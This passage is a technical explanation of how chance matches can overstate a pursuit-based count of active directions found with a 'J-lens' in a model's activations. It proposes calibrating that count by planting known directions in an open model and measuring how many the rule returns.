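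A rough calculation suggests that chance matches could inflate the count substantially. Suppose 25 equally strong planted directions make up 18% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional activation, and the rest is evenly spread noise. The dictionary has 100,000 directions that barely overlap. Each planted direction adds about 0.72%, so pursuit should find nearly all of them first. The best chance match with the remaining noise then adds about 0.37%, while the random control's 26th pick adds only about 0.29%.

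The J-lens therefore stays ahead of the control even after all the planted directions have been picked. Its chance matches become as weak as the control's only after at least eight more picks, so the rule gives a count in the mid-thirties or higher. In this simple case, that overstates the true number by at least a third.

Real J-lens directions overlap, which could reduce the error. A researcher could measure this effect by planting near-duplicates such as "limit" and "Limit", and could plant the shared animal direction from the earlier example to see how many words the rule returns for one idea.

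Anyone with an open model and its J-lens could run these tests and plot the measured count against the number of directions planted. If planting 18 directions typically gave a count of 25, for example, an occupancy of 25 in that model would mean about 18 active directions. The correction would differ between models. It would also depend on how strong the planted directions were, because directions barely stronger than chance are hard to count with any rule of this kind.
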